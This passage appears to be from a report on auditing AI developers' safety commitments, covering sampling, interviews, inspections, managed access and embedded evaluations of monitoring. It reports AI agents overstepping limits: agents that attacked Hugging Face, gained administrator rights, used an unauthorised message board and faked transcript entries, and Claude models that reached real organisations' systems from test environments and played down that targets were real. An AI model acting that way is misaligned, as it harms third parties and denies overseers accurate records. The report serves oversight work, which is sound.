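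AS 1105 gives auditors three ways to choose what to examine: take everything, pick specific items, or draw a sample. If a developer has a dozen major models, the auditor can check them all. If it has hundreds of variants, the auditor can use a random sample to estimate results for the whole set, which a hand-picked selection does not allow. Hand-picking is still useful for checking the models most likely to have problems, such as those launched just before a deadline or through an emergency approval.

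The illustrative table below gives the chance that a random sample includes at least one violation. It assumes a list of 200 models and an auditor who always recognises a violation in the records.

| Models in the sample | Four violations on the list | One violation on the list | Violations only among models missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 10% | 0% |
| 60 | 76% | 30% | 0% |
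| 100 | 94% | 50% | 0% |
| All 200 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Inspectors who check a modest sample are likely to notice if a developer habitually skips tests, but they will probably miss a single lapse. No sample can include a violation that is missing from the list it is drawn from, so checking that the list is complete may be more useful than taking a larger sample.

The figures also assume the developer cannot influence which files are selected. The auditor should choose the sample, reveal it only when asking for the files, and allow hours or a couple of days for delivery. The revised fraud standard strengthens the requirement to make some procedures unpredictable. In an AI audit, that could mean adding a few models from an earlier period or asking for a type of record that last year's auditor didn't request.

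#### Matching policies to what happened

For each model in the sample, the auditor compares different kinds of records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts a developer's information into four types that also suit an outside audit. Structural information, such as safety policies and organisation charts, sets out who should do what. Procedural information includes internal reports and the design of controls. Operational information covers staff interviews, incident records and internal test output. Technical information covers logs, code and monitoring systems.

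A violation is most likely to appear as a mismatch between different types of document. For example, the policy might require a test before launch and the approval minutes might record that the test was complete, while the log shows the first user four days before the test began. Each document might look normal on its own. Incident records are especially useful because the staff who wrote them were trying to fix a fault and probably weren't thinking about the audit. A ticket reporting that a model had crashed for the whole coding team shows that the whole team was using it.

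AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can produce logs too large for people to read. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe how evaluators investigating the July attack on Hugging Face delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An auditor who does the same should also read a random sample of the logs and count what the agents missed. Otherwise, nobody knows how likely the search is to detect a problem.

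#### Testing for omissions

Comparing the list with a second source is the main test for missing records, but auditors can also use simpler ones. They can look for gaps in numbered series of tickets, meetings or model versions, and for documents that other documents mention but nobody has supplied. They can ask for the developer's deletion rules and check whether anything was deleted earlier than those rules allow. If they already know of a relevant document from a news report or a former employee, they can make a general request that should cover it and see whether the developer supplies it. A document may be missing only because of poor filing, but its absence still disproves any claim that the set is complete.

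The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but it requires them to do extra work when something suggests that a document isn't genuine. The revised international standard has a similar rule, and its fact sheet warns that companies may use technology to commit fraud. A language model can quickly write a year of plausible meeting minutes, so a coherent set of documents now deserves less trust than it once did. It is safer to read the minutes in the system where staff created them, along with their editing history, than to accept exported copies.

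Developers often pass on records from third parties, such as a cloud provider's usage report or a contractor's test results. A PCAOB rule covers the equivalent records in financial audits for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). It requires the auditor to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must then test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should prevent changes. An AI auditor can often avoid this work by asking the contractor directly for a copy, if the developer lets the contractor reply.

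#### How far submitted evidence can go

Lam and colleagues distinguish between auditors who test a system themselves and auditors who check evidence that the audited company submits. They prefer the second kind, partly because it is cheaper at scale and partly because auditors who run their own tests may lack the distance to judge them impartially. They acknowledge, however, that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

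Their example is New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software, where submitted evidence can work well because the auditor knows which system is under examination. Such evidence is much weaker for showing that a developer tested *every* model, because the developer also decides which models to include. An AI auditor can accept submitted evidence about known models and still insist on looking for unknown ones.

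Questionnaires have the same limitation. In METR's pilot exercise in early 2026, all four participating developers answered questionnaires. Asking several companies the same questions lets an auditor compare their answers and notice when one developer gives dates and numbers where another gives only a general assurance. But a written reply usually gives the company's position as agreed by lawyers and managers, and leaves out any disagreement among the staff. Questionnaires are therefore most useful early in an audit, when they produce specific claims that the auditor can test against records and in interviews.

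### Choosing whom to interview

Interviews can uncover facts that nobody wrote down. As Baker and colleagues explain, they rely on how hard it is to get many people to keep the same secret, and interviewees may reveal a violation by accident. Large AI projects involve many people. The published credits list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But a violation may involve far fewer people, and a developer that wants to hide one can restrict it to a small, loyal group.

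Who picks the interviewees therefore matters a great deal. Suppose five of a developer's 300 technical staff know that colleagues used an untested model. If the developer chooses, the auditor may meet none of them. If the auditor picks 15 of the 300 at random, the chance of meeting at least one is 23 per cent. If the auditor can identify 40 people whose jobs involve testing or launching models, and those 40 include the five, picking 15 of them at random raises the chance to 92 per cent. Even then, the person may not mention the model.

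Baker and colleagues suggest which staff would know about which violations. AI researchers and engineers might notice a false claim about a model or its test results. People who oversee a computing cluster might know about an undeclared job on it, while an undeclared data centre would also involve builders, suppliers and staff in finance and procurement. For the biological-weapons promise, the auditor would want to interview someone who runs the tests, someone who grants access to new models, an engineer who was on call during launch week, and several ordinary users. The auditor would also interview managers, but mainly to have them explain decisions, since they may know less than their staff about what happened.

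The auditor also needs to check the staff list used to choose interviewees. Baker and colleagues propose comparing it with publications and social media, checking whether people have the knowledge their supposed roles require, and asking whether the headcount is normal for that kind of work. Names in access logs and incident tickets are also good sources, as are former employees, although the auditor should find out what confidentiality agreements the former employees have signed.

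### Conducting the interviews

Managers should not attend their staff's interviews. Even a well-meaning manager makes it harder for an employee to admit that the team skipped a step, and a manager involved in a violation would learn what the auditor knows.

Whether the developer's lawyers should attend interviews is a harder question. They have legitimate reasons to be there, particularly if the company is facing a lawsuit or an interview might touch on confidential legal advice. But they represent the company, not the employee, who may worry about what the lawyers will report back. One compromise is to agree on the topics beforehand, as Baker and colleagues recommend for protecting secrets, and have the lawyer wait nearby in case a question seems to go beyond those topics. The employee could still bring a lawyer or colleague of their choice. If the developer insists on having its lawyer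 in the room, the auditor should give reassuring answers less weight than usual, but give admissions at least as much.

Interviews work best when the auditor asks everyone the same short set of questions and is free to follow up on anything unexpected. The shared questions make the accounts comparable, and the follow-ups can uncover matters that the auditor did not know to ask about. Open questions should come first because they reveal less about what the auditor is looking for. "Tell me how this model went from training to everyday use" reveals less than "Was the test finished before 3 June?", which shows both the concern and the preferred answer.

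Auditors can also use interviews to check the documents. Baker and colleagues point out that employees who know nothing about a violation may still know something that conflicts with the company's declarations. An engineer could read the list of models and say whether any they used are missing. If the list is too sensitive for the auditor to see in full, the engineer could read the relevant part on a supervised computer, with representatives of both sides in the room but unable to see the screen.

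#### Comparing accounts and noticing coaching

To keep accounts separate, the auditor can hold related interviews close together, ideally on one day, and ask each person to describe events from memory before showing them any document. The accounts will differ even when everyone is honest, since people may disagree about dates, who attended a meeting and how serious a delay was. Differences matter when they concern facts that determine whether the promise was kept, such as whether the coding team already had access when the test began. The revised fraud standard requires financial auditors to investigate conflicting answers, and AI auditors should adopt the same rule.

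Agreement is harder to interpret, because accounts that share a source count as only one piece of evidence. If three managers have all read the same dashboard, their accounts add little to what it shows, even if all three are honest. The auditor should therefore ask each person how they know what they describe.

Coached witnesses may use the same unusual phrases, describe the policy instead of what their team did, or know details they would not have learned in their job. They may answer the expected questions fluently but be vague about related ones, such as which chat channel announced the launch or what broke in the first week. These signs don't prove concealment, because companies often brief staff before an audit and a nervous employee may reread the policy the night before. The simplest check is to ask how the person prepared, whom they spoke to and what they read, and then to request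 any briefing notes. The auditor can also ask a few questions that the logs have already answered. If someone gets those wrong, whatever the reason, their other answers may also be unreliable.

Current technology is little help in detecting lies. Baker and colleagues observe that more reliable lie detection would make interviews more robust, but they do not recommend developing it because it would be easy to abuse. Without it, an interview is most valuable when it yields details that can be checked, such as a date, a file name or the name of another user.

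### Protecting staff who speak

Employees may withhold information because they fear for their jobs, feel loyal to colleagues, own shares in the company, or believe a confidentiality agreement forbids them to talk. Some will assume the auditor already knows. The fear of losing their jobs has some basis, since Baker and colleagues cite reporting from 2024 that AI companies had in some cases suppressed whistleblowers.

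One proposal for treaty inspections is to send all relevant employees, at regular intervals, on private visits of equal length to a building that the inspectors control, so that someone who reports a violation looks no different from someone who has nothing to report. A private auditor can copy much of this with little effort by interviewing enough people that no one stands out, meeting them away from the developer's offices, and booking the same amount of time for each interview and using all of it. The auditor should keep the notes and leave out of the report any details that only one person could have known.

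The auditor also has to avoid exposing sources through follow-up requests. If an engineer mentions an untested model on Tuesday and the auditor requests that model's logs on Wednesday, the developer can guess who talked. Requesting six months of logs for every model conceals the source but creates more work for both sides.

These precautions do not replace legal protection, and the Illinois Act's whistleblower section may not cover an employee who talks only to the auditor. The auditor should explain this before the interview and tell the employee which channels the law does protect. To fill part of the gap, the developer could promise in a written contract not to punish anyone for answering the auditor's questions, release staff from confidentiality agreements for that purpose, and let the auditor send this promise directly to everyone on the interview list.

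A whistleblower channel lets staff raise concerns even if the auditor never selects them for an interview. The revised fraud standard requires financial auditors to understand a company's whistleblower programme. For an AI developer, that would mean finding out who receives reports, whether staff can stay anonymous, how many reports arrived and what happened to each. If no reports arrived all year, the company might be well run, or staff might not trust the channel. To help distinguish between these, the auditor can ask each interviewee where they would take a concern and what they would expect to happen.

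Rewards can encourage people to report violations. Baker and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information helps produce, and reported about $600 million in awards for 2023. Rewards may also attract false accusations, so they suggest paying only when someone can confirm the allegation independently. They are unsure whether rewards would overcome a determined effort to keep a violation secret within a loyal group.

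### When staff do not know what happened

Interviews only work if somebody at the company knows the answer, and that is becoming less safe to assume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. Anthropic also reported that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its research and development work as of August 2026, where leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises and approves the output. An engineer who can't explain why a model went live before its test may be hiding something, or may have approved an AI agent's change without looking at it closely.

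Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this understanding directly with a comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a substantial piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The people responsible then explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. No single person has to know everything, but someone in the group must understand each important aspect.

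Under the proposal, staff need a thorough grasp of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process they followed, and good familiarity with the main findings and analysis. They do not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry as a whole understands. If a group fails, it must pause work on that contribution, and any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the problem. The group can appeal. Repeated failures would cost the unit its authority to release anything and could force it to withdraw earlier releases.

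A team can understand its work perfectly and still break a rule, so passing such an audit isn't evidence of compliance. Failing is evidence of a violation only if the rule requires human understanding. The proposed penalty could also lead staff to rehearse for the meeting, although rehearsal may improve their understanding.

The method is still useful to a compliance auditor, because it is hard to coach people on work that the auditor picks at short notice and examines in depth. It also helps the auditor understand why engineers can't answer some questions. If they can describe most of a launch in detail but not the days before the test, the auditor should ask more about those days. If they can describe hardly any of it, the auditor should turn to the logs of the AI agents that did the work. A developer in that position may be unable to know whether it kept its promise, in which case its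 managers' signed assurances are very weak evidence that it did.

Baker and colleagues are also concerned that as AI takes over more engineering work, fewer people will take part in any project, so there will be fewer potential witnesses to a violation. Some who remain, such as data-centre staff, may know little about which models ran and why. Over time, auditors will probably have to rely less on interviews and more on technical records.

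### An example: one engineer contradicts the file

Suppose an auditor is checking whether a developer kept its biological-weapons promise in the first half of the year. The two have agreed that use by more than 20 employees counts as wide use, and that a retrained variant counts as a new model. The developer supplies a list of 12 models with a test report for each, and every test predates the model's recorded launch. Three managers separately describe the same procedure, and the head of research signs a statement that the list is complete.

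This evidence is mildly reassuring. If the auditor initially put the chance of a violation at 10 per cent, and judges that a violator would be four-fifths as likely as a compliant developer to produce such a file and such interviews, the estimate falls to about 8 per cent.

The auditor then interviews an engineer whose name they found on the on-call rota. The auditor asks what she was working on in June, and she mentions a coding model that is not on the list. She says "everyone on the tools floor" had been using it for about three weeks, and she recalls a colleague complaining that its biological-weapons test was still pending.

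She may have confused the model with a similar one, misremembered the month, or repeated an office rumour. But the auditor chose her, she had no obvious motive, and she described something specific without knowing what the auditor was looking for. Suppose that in this situation 20 per cent of violators and 1 per cent of compliers would produce such an account. The likelihood ratio is then 20, and the estimate rises from 8 to 64 per cent. A volunteer who approached the auditor would deserve somewhat less weight, because a large company may well have an employee with a grievance or a misunderstanding. If 20 per cent of violators and 5 per cent of compliers would produce such a volunteer, the likelihood ratio would be 4, and the estimate would rise from 8 to 26 per cent.

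The change affects more than this one model. The 12 test reports may all be genuine, and they remain good evidence about the 12 models. But the auditor can no longer treat the list as complete and needs to reopen every conclusion that depended on it. AS 1105 similarly requires financial auditors to resolve an inconsistency and then determine how it affects the rest of the audit.

The managers probably agreed because they relied on one shared source, perhaps the safety team's launch tracker, which would have left out any model that staff had labelled an experiment. In that case, they would be mistaken but not dishonest. The auditor should ask each of them how they knew that the list was complete, and ask the head of research which systems the company searched before the signature. Accusing anyone of lying would be premature and would reveal that somebody had contradicted them.

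For the same reason, the auditor should start by requesting the access records of every internal model from January to June, rather than by asking the developer to explain the coding model. Asking for an explanation might expose the engineer and give a dishonest manager time to alter the logs, although Baker and colleagues reasonably suggest that a request for clarification can settle some ambiguous findings. The auditor should extract the records themselves if the developer allows it. The records should show how many people used the coding model and when, and the testing team's queue would show when the model's test began and ended. Another user could give a separate account, provided the auditor picks that person from the access records and not on the engineer's suggestion.

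The auditor now knows which model and which weeks to examine, so the logs should provide strong evidence. Suppose they have a 90 per cent chance of showing a violation that occurred and a 5 per cent chance of appearing to show one that didn't. If they show 60 employees using the model before it was tested, the estimated probability of a violation rises to 97 per cent. The auditor should then let the developer correct factual errors before reaching a conclusion, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits generally. The developer might show, for example, that 45 of the 60 accounts belonged to automated tests.

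If the logs show only eight users before the test, the estimate falls to 16 per cent. That is still twice what it was before the interview, because the engineer's account remains unexplained and the model is missing from the list. The auditor would want to know why the developer left it off and whether other experimental models are missing too.

The developer may also refuse to share the logs or have already deleted them. The estimate then stays near 64 per cent, with the exact figure depending on which of these happened. The auditor can look for traces of the model in billing records and incident tickets, but those may show only that it existed, not how many people were using it before the test. To find that out, the auditor would need access to the developer's systems.

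## Inspecting systems, data centres and contractors

Suppose the developer lets the auditor read every log at its headquarters. The auditor finds that only eight people there used the coding model before its biological-weapons test, too few to break the promise, and that nobody used any other untested model. This is good evidence about headquarters, but an affiliate abroad could have used an untested model on rented servers for months without leaving a trace in those logs. Because opening the logs could not have exposed the affiliate, the developer would have been about as likely to consent whether or not there was a violation elsewhere. For such a violation, the likelihood ratio of consent at headquarters is therefore close to 1.

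A clean search of headquarters also gives no reassurance about violations that left traces only elsewhere. Suppose an auditor estimates a 10 per cent chance of a violation, made up of a 6 per cent chance of one at headquarters and a 4 per cent chance of one that left traces only elsewhere. If a search of headquarters with 90 per cent detection power and a 5 per cent false alarm rate finds nothing, the chance of a violation at headquarters falls to 0.7 per cent, while the chance of one elsewhere rises slightly, to 4.2 per cent. More than four-fifths of the remaining risk is then in places the auditor hasn't searched, and another month at headquarters would not reduce that part of the risk.

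### Declared and undeclared work

The auditor needs to check the developer's account of its sites and computing use for accuracy and completeness, as it did with the list of models. Nuclear inspectors check a state's declaration for the same two things.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unauthorised training in known data centres from undeclared data centres. Inspectors can visit known data centres to look for unauthorised training, but the paper suggests they would probably also need chips that keep activity logs, because servers look much the same whatever they are running. To find an undeclared data centre, inspectors first need some reason to look in a particular place.

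An auditor can work out how large an undeclared activity would have to be for the search to probably find it, but nobody can fully prove that everything was declared.

### The incidents at Anthropic's testing contractor

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for models that had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved test environments run by Irregular, an outside company that helps measure the models' hacking skills. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected to the internet. Neither company had noticed, and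 neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then.

An auditor who relied only on documents and interviews would probably have missed this. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, and Anthropic's staff believed it. The evidence was in Irregular's set-up and in the transcripts of the runs, and Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts.

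The first search also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, but it later concluded that the models had been reckless and had played down evidence that their targets were real.

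Anthropic published all of this itself, and the incidents don't establish that it broke a rule. But if a developer had promised to seal off such tests, incidents like these would have broken that promise at a contractor's site while the developer's own files showed full compliance.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation and monitor the runs as they happen. These checks should leave records, which an auditor can request from the contractor and compare with Anthropic's.

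### Finding the related facilities

As with the list of models, the auditor can check the developer's own list of affiliates, data centres, cloud providers and contractors against other records.

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can miss a facility |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and supplier payments | Testing contractors, cloud providers, research affiliates | A shell company may have signed and paid |
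| Cloud bills | Rented computing, often by region and date | An affiliate may hold the account |
| Chip inventories and delivery addresses | Hardware the developer owns, and where it went | Leased or older chips may not appear |
| Electricity bills and meter readings | Sites using more power than their declared chips need | Another heavy user on the same supply may mask the difference |
| Outside accounts with access to unreleased models | Testing contractors and early customers | The developer may have sent a copy of the model instead |

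Several of these gaps match evasion methods that Wasil and colleagues list for states, including shell companies, older chips and disguised power use. A private auditor has to rely mostly on the developer's ledgers, but governments could also use customs data, banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and infrared satellite images that show heat from a large server hall.

#### Who can consent

The developer can open its own offices and the data centres it owns to inspectors. An affiliate may be a separate company with its own directors and subject to a different country's laws. In a rented data centre, the landlord controls the building, the cloud provider controls many of the usage records, and other customers keep confidential data on nearby machines. A testing contractor may also work for the developer's rivals. If a site is used for classified work, the government would also have to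 agree to an inspection.

The auditor should establish who controls access to each facility before asking to visit, or they may mistake a contractor's refusal for the developer's. The best time to secure a contractor's consent is when the developer signs the contract, which could require the contractor to keep certain logs, admit the developer's auditors and answer their questions directly. A statute like the one in Illinois places its audit duty on the developer, so without such a clause a contractor may be free to refuse.

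#### Preserving logs and choosing sites

Before revealing which sites they will visit, the auditor should ask every facility on the map to suspend routine deletion. The January incident at Anthropic came to light about seven months later, when a contractor that deleted its network logs after 90 days would have had none from the incident to compare with the transcripts.

The auditor should also ask for an early copy of the most important logs and record a hash of each file, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file is altered. A hash doesn't prove that a log was accurate when it was copied. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that held it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,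 reasoning and collaboration*, thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but could not rule it out. Auditors of AI developers therefore need copies that neither the staff nor the AI agents under investigation can change.

The auditor should usually start with sites linked to unexplained discrepancies, such as an address that received chips but isn't on the developer's list. Contractors that handle models without the usual safeguards should also get priority. Adding a few sites at random stops the developer from predicting which sites won't be inspected, but random selection alone can easily miss a violation. If one of 30 mapped facilities has a hidden violation, a random sample of five will include that facility only 17 per cent of the time.

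#### Reconciling computing use with declared projects

The auditor then compares the computing power the developer had with the work it declared. In this illustrative case, the developer has 100,000 AI chips, which could supply 434 million chip-hours between January and June. It recorded 200 million for training, 156 million for experiments, testing and serving users, and 65 million for idle time and repairs. That leaves 13 million chip-hours, or 3 per cent, unexplained.

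A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the three state laws, would not fit into that gap. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice, such a run takes about 69 million chip-hours. A run a sixth of that size would fit. Almost any breach of the biological-weapons promise would also fit, since an eight-chip server running an untested model for three weeks uses only about 4,000 chip-hours. Reconciliation is therefore a good way to look for large undeclared training runs but nearly useless for finding a small group that used a model too early. To find such a group, the auditor needs access permissions and storage records.

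Staff could also have hidden an undeclared run by booking it to a declared project, so the auditor should trace a sample of the largest jobs to the models they produced. Electricity bills offer a rough check on the number of chips. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts. If a site that declares that many draws 200 megawatts, the operator should explain the difference. Wasil and colleagues caution that such coarse measurements may detect only large violations.

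### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Most developers will have something on their systems that an outsider shouldn't see. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for handling this problem during challenge inspections, which one state can request if it suspects another of a violation.

The inspected state must let inspectors establish the facts relevant to the suspicion, but it may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. It can clear papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking for particular listed chemicals. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of entering all of them.

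If the state gives less than full access, the concern stays open and the state must make every reasonable effort to offer other means of resolving it. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that refused to show usage logs because they contain customers' messages would have to propose another way to find out who used the model before its test. AI developers have no such duty unless a law or contract creates one, so the auditor should write it into the audit agreement. For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators receive whatever they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should give them.

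The auditor also has to judge whether the alternative would have revealed a violation if there were one. In the coding-model example, a clean result from logs with 90 per cent detection power cut the estimate from 64 to 16 per cent. A summary table prepared by the developer might have a detection power of only 20 per cent. With the same 5 per cent false alarm rate, a clean table would cut the estimate only to 60 per cent. A better alternative would be a short program that counts users by date. Both sides could read its code and watch it run on the original logs, and only the totals would leave the building.

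States did not use challenge inspections in the convention's first 25 years, so experience with these rules comes mainly from practice exercises. Nobody has seen how well the rules work against a state with something to hide.

### Complementary access in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more practical experience. Under the usual safeguards agreements, its routine inspections concentrate on agreed points in declared facilities. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, based on a model text from 1997, which gives inspectors complementary access to more places. These include any building on a nuclear site, uranium mines and, in some circumstances, other locations the agency selects. Inspectors can look around, examine records and wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material.

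A main purpose of these visits is to check that nothing is undeclared. The state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, but the agency must still be able to obtain credible assurance about the location. If the state can't provide access to some kinds of location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way.

The table applies both approaches to three things that AI developers commonly protect. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

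| Secret | Managed access to declared work | Complementary access to look for undeclared work |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer computes a hash of the model in use while the auditor watches, and the auditor compares it with the hash in the test record | The auditor picks storage systems and sees the sizes, dates and hashes of large files, without opening them |
| Source code | The auditor reads relevant files on a supervised computer and takes no copies | The auditor picks servers and asks which program each is running and for which project |
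| Customer data | The developer replaces names with codes and hides messages, leaving account types and dates | The auditor picks large accounts from a cloud provider's coded list, and the provider shows whether any belongs to an affiliate |

Converting a model to another numerical format changes its hash even if the model behaves almost identically. A hash mismatch therefore needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove that anyone swapped the model. When customer data is coded, the auditor should check a few entries against the originals under supervision. Otherwise, the developer could hide an internal team by giving it a customer code.

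Courts and regulators already use similar precautions. Charnock and colleagues note that lawyers in American patent cases read source code on the owner's secured computers, and that the European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable rooms with read-only access to a bank's systems. Charnock and colleagues also suggest waiting periods before evaluators can join a rival developer, because evaluators may remember valuable ideas even if they copy nothing.

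The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker for physical traces, because an engineer can delete a log in seconds, whereas uranium particles are hard to clean up completely. An AI inspector who arrives at an undeclared site may find nothing unless someone else, such as a cloud provider or electricity company, has kept a record.

### What the first embedded assessments did

Embedded assessments are the closest that outside evaluators have come to inspecting AI developers' systems from within. In the first, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its internal AI agents. METR (2026) reported that the employee found several new weaknesses, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses. The company received a 26-page report on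 the exercise, but only some of METR's own staff saw even a redacted version.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring that summer. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found weaknesses too. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify the repairs. At about the same time, the two organisations investigated the Hugging Face attack.

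| | Anthropic's monitoring | OpenAI's monitoring | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | March | 21 July to 11 August | 29 July to 16 August |
| Evaluators | One | Two | Three |
| Time | Three weeks | About three weeks | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Main limits | Covered only part of the monitoring | Escorts on site; devices never left the premises | OpenAI set the dates in scope; no direct access to infrastructure data |
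| Full report | 26 pages, to Anthropic | 61 pages, to OpenAI; public summary only | Detailed public report, with redactions |

The second pilot also found that only about 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its more capable models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If violations were spread evenly across that traffic, a later audit of the same records that caught 90 per cent of those in the monitored part would catch only 68 to 85 per cent overall. It would catch fewer if violators preferred the unmonitored part.

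OpenAI planned two days on site for the Hugging Face investigation, then invited the evaluators back twice after they raised questions about the data. At first they had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

Wijk and colleagues then tested how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant agents' activity, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90 per cent of it, because parts of many transcripts were missing. Agents had also faked entries in some of the transcripts, though the evaluators found only small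 and obvious cases.

This was a strong check on a known incident, but it could reveal little about undeclared ones and did not cover the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's readiness to supply more data is mildly favourable evidence about the known incident, which was already public. The evaluators' only payment was about $400,000 in computing credits, but they acknowledged that not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outsiders had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

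### Current access terms

Anthropic announced broader terms in October. It gave six METR employees company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to narrow redactions.

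METR is the only evaluator on these terms, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Groups in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic directly pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it, Tom's Guide reported. METR's investigation of the testing incidents has a separate agreement, which runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The agreement gives METR access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff, but only Irregular can grant access to its own systems.

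OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors, whose access can include source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each has a specific task:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against the company.
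- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the quality and coverage of some of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI restricts its assessors more tightly than Anthropic does. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it selects the staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with them. A critic of the programme said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)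 that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen such programmes, for which no standards yet exist.

For a compliance auditor, the choice of subjects matters as much as access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Terms like Apollo's would also make it hard to find a witness like the engineer who mentioned the unlisted coding model, because the developer would have had to approve her first.

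## Interpreting refusals, delays and redactions

After the engineer mentioned an unlisted coding model, the auditor estimated a 64 per cent chance that the developer had broken its biological-weapons promise. The access records could largely settle whether it had. Suppose the auditor asks for them and the developer replies that it can't release them "for security reasons". Whoever replied may have misread the request, lacked the authority to agree to it, or expected a narrower request to follow. How much the reply should count against the developer depends a good deal on what the auditor does next.

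### Handling a refusal

1. Record the exact request, including its date, who received it, which systems and months it covered, and which question the records would have answered.
2. Ask for the reason in writing, item by item, from someone with the authority to say yes. An auditor can test "the logs contain customers' names", but can do little with "security".
3. Test the reason. Has the developer already shown the same material to a contractor or investor? Does the reason cover everything withheld, or only one week of a six-month request?
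4. Offer a less revealing way to answer the same question, using managed access.
5. Set a deadline based on how long the work should take, and ask the developer to preserve the records in the meantime.
6. Decide what to infer, and write down why. The inference should concern only the question that the records would have answered.

The fourth step is usually the most informative. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a refusal raised the estimated probability of a violation only from 10 to 13 per cent if 40 per cent of compliers would refuse log access for security reasons. Suppose the auditor then offers to run a program that only counts users by date. Among developers that refused the logs, perhaps 80 per cent of violators but only 10 per cent of compliers would refuse this too. A second refusal would raise the estimate from 13 to 55 per cent, while acceptance would lower it to about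 3 per cent, before anyone had seen the totals. The auditor loses little by making the offer, and it lets developers show that their security worry is genuine.

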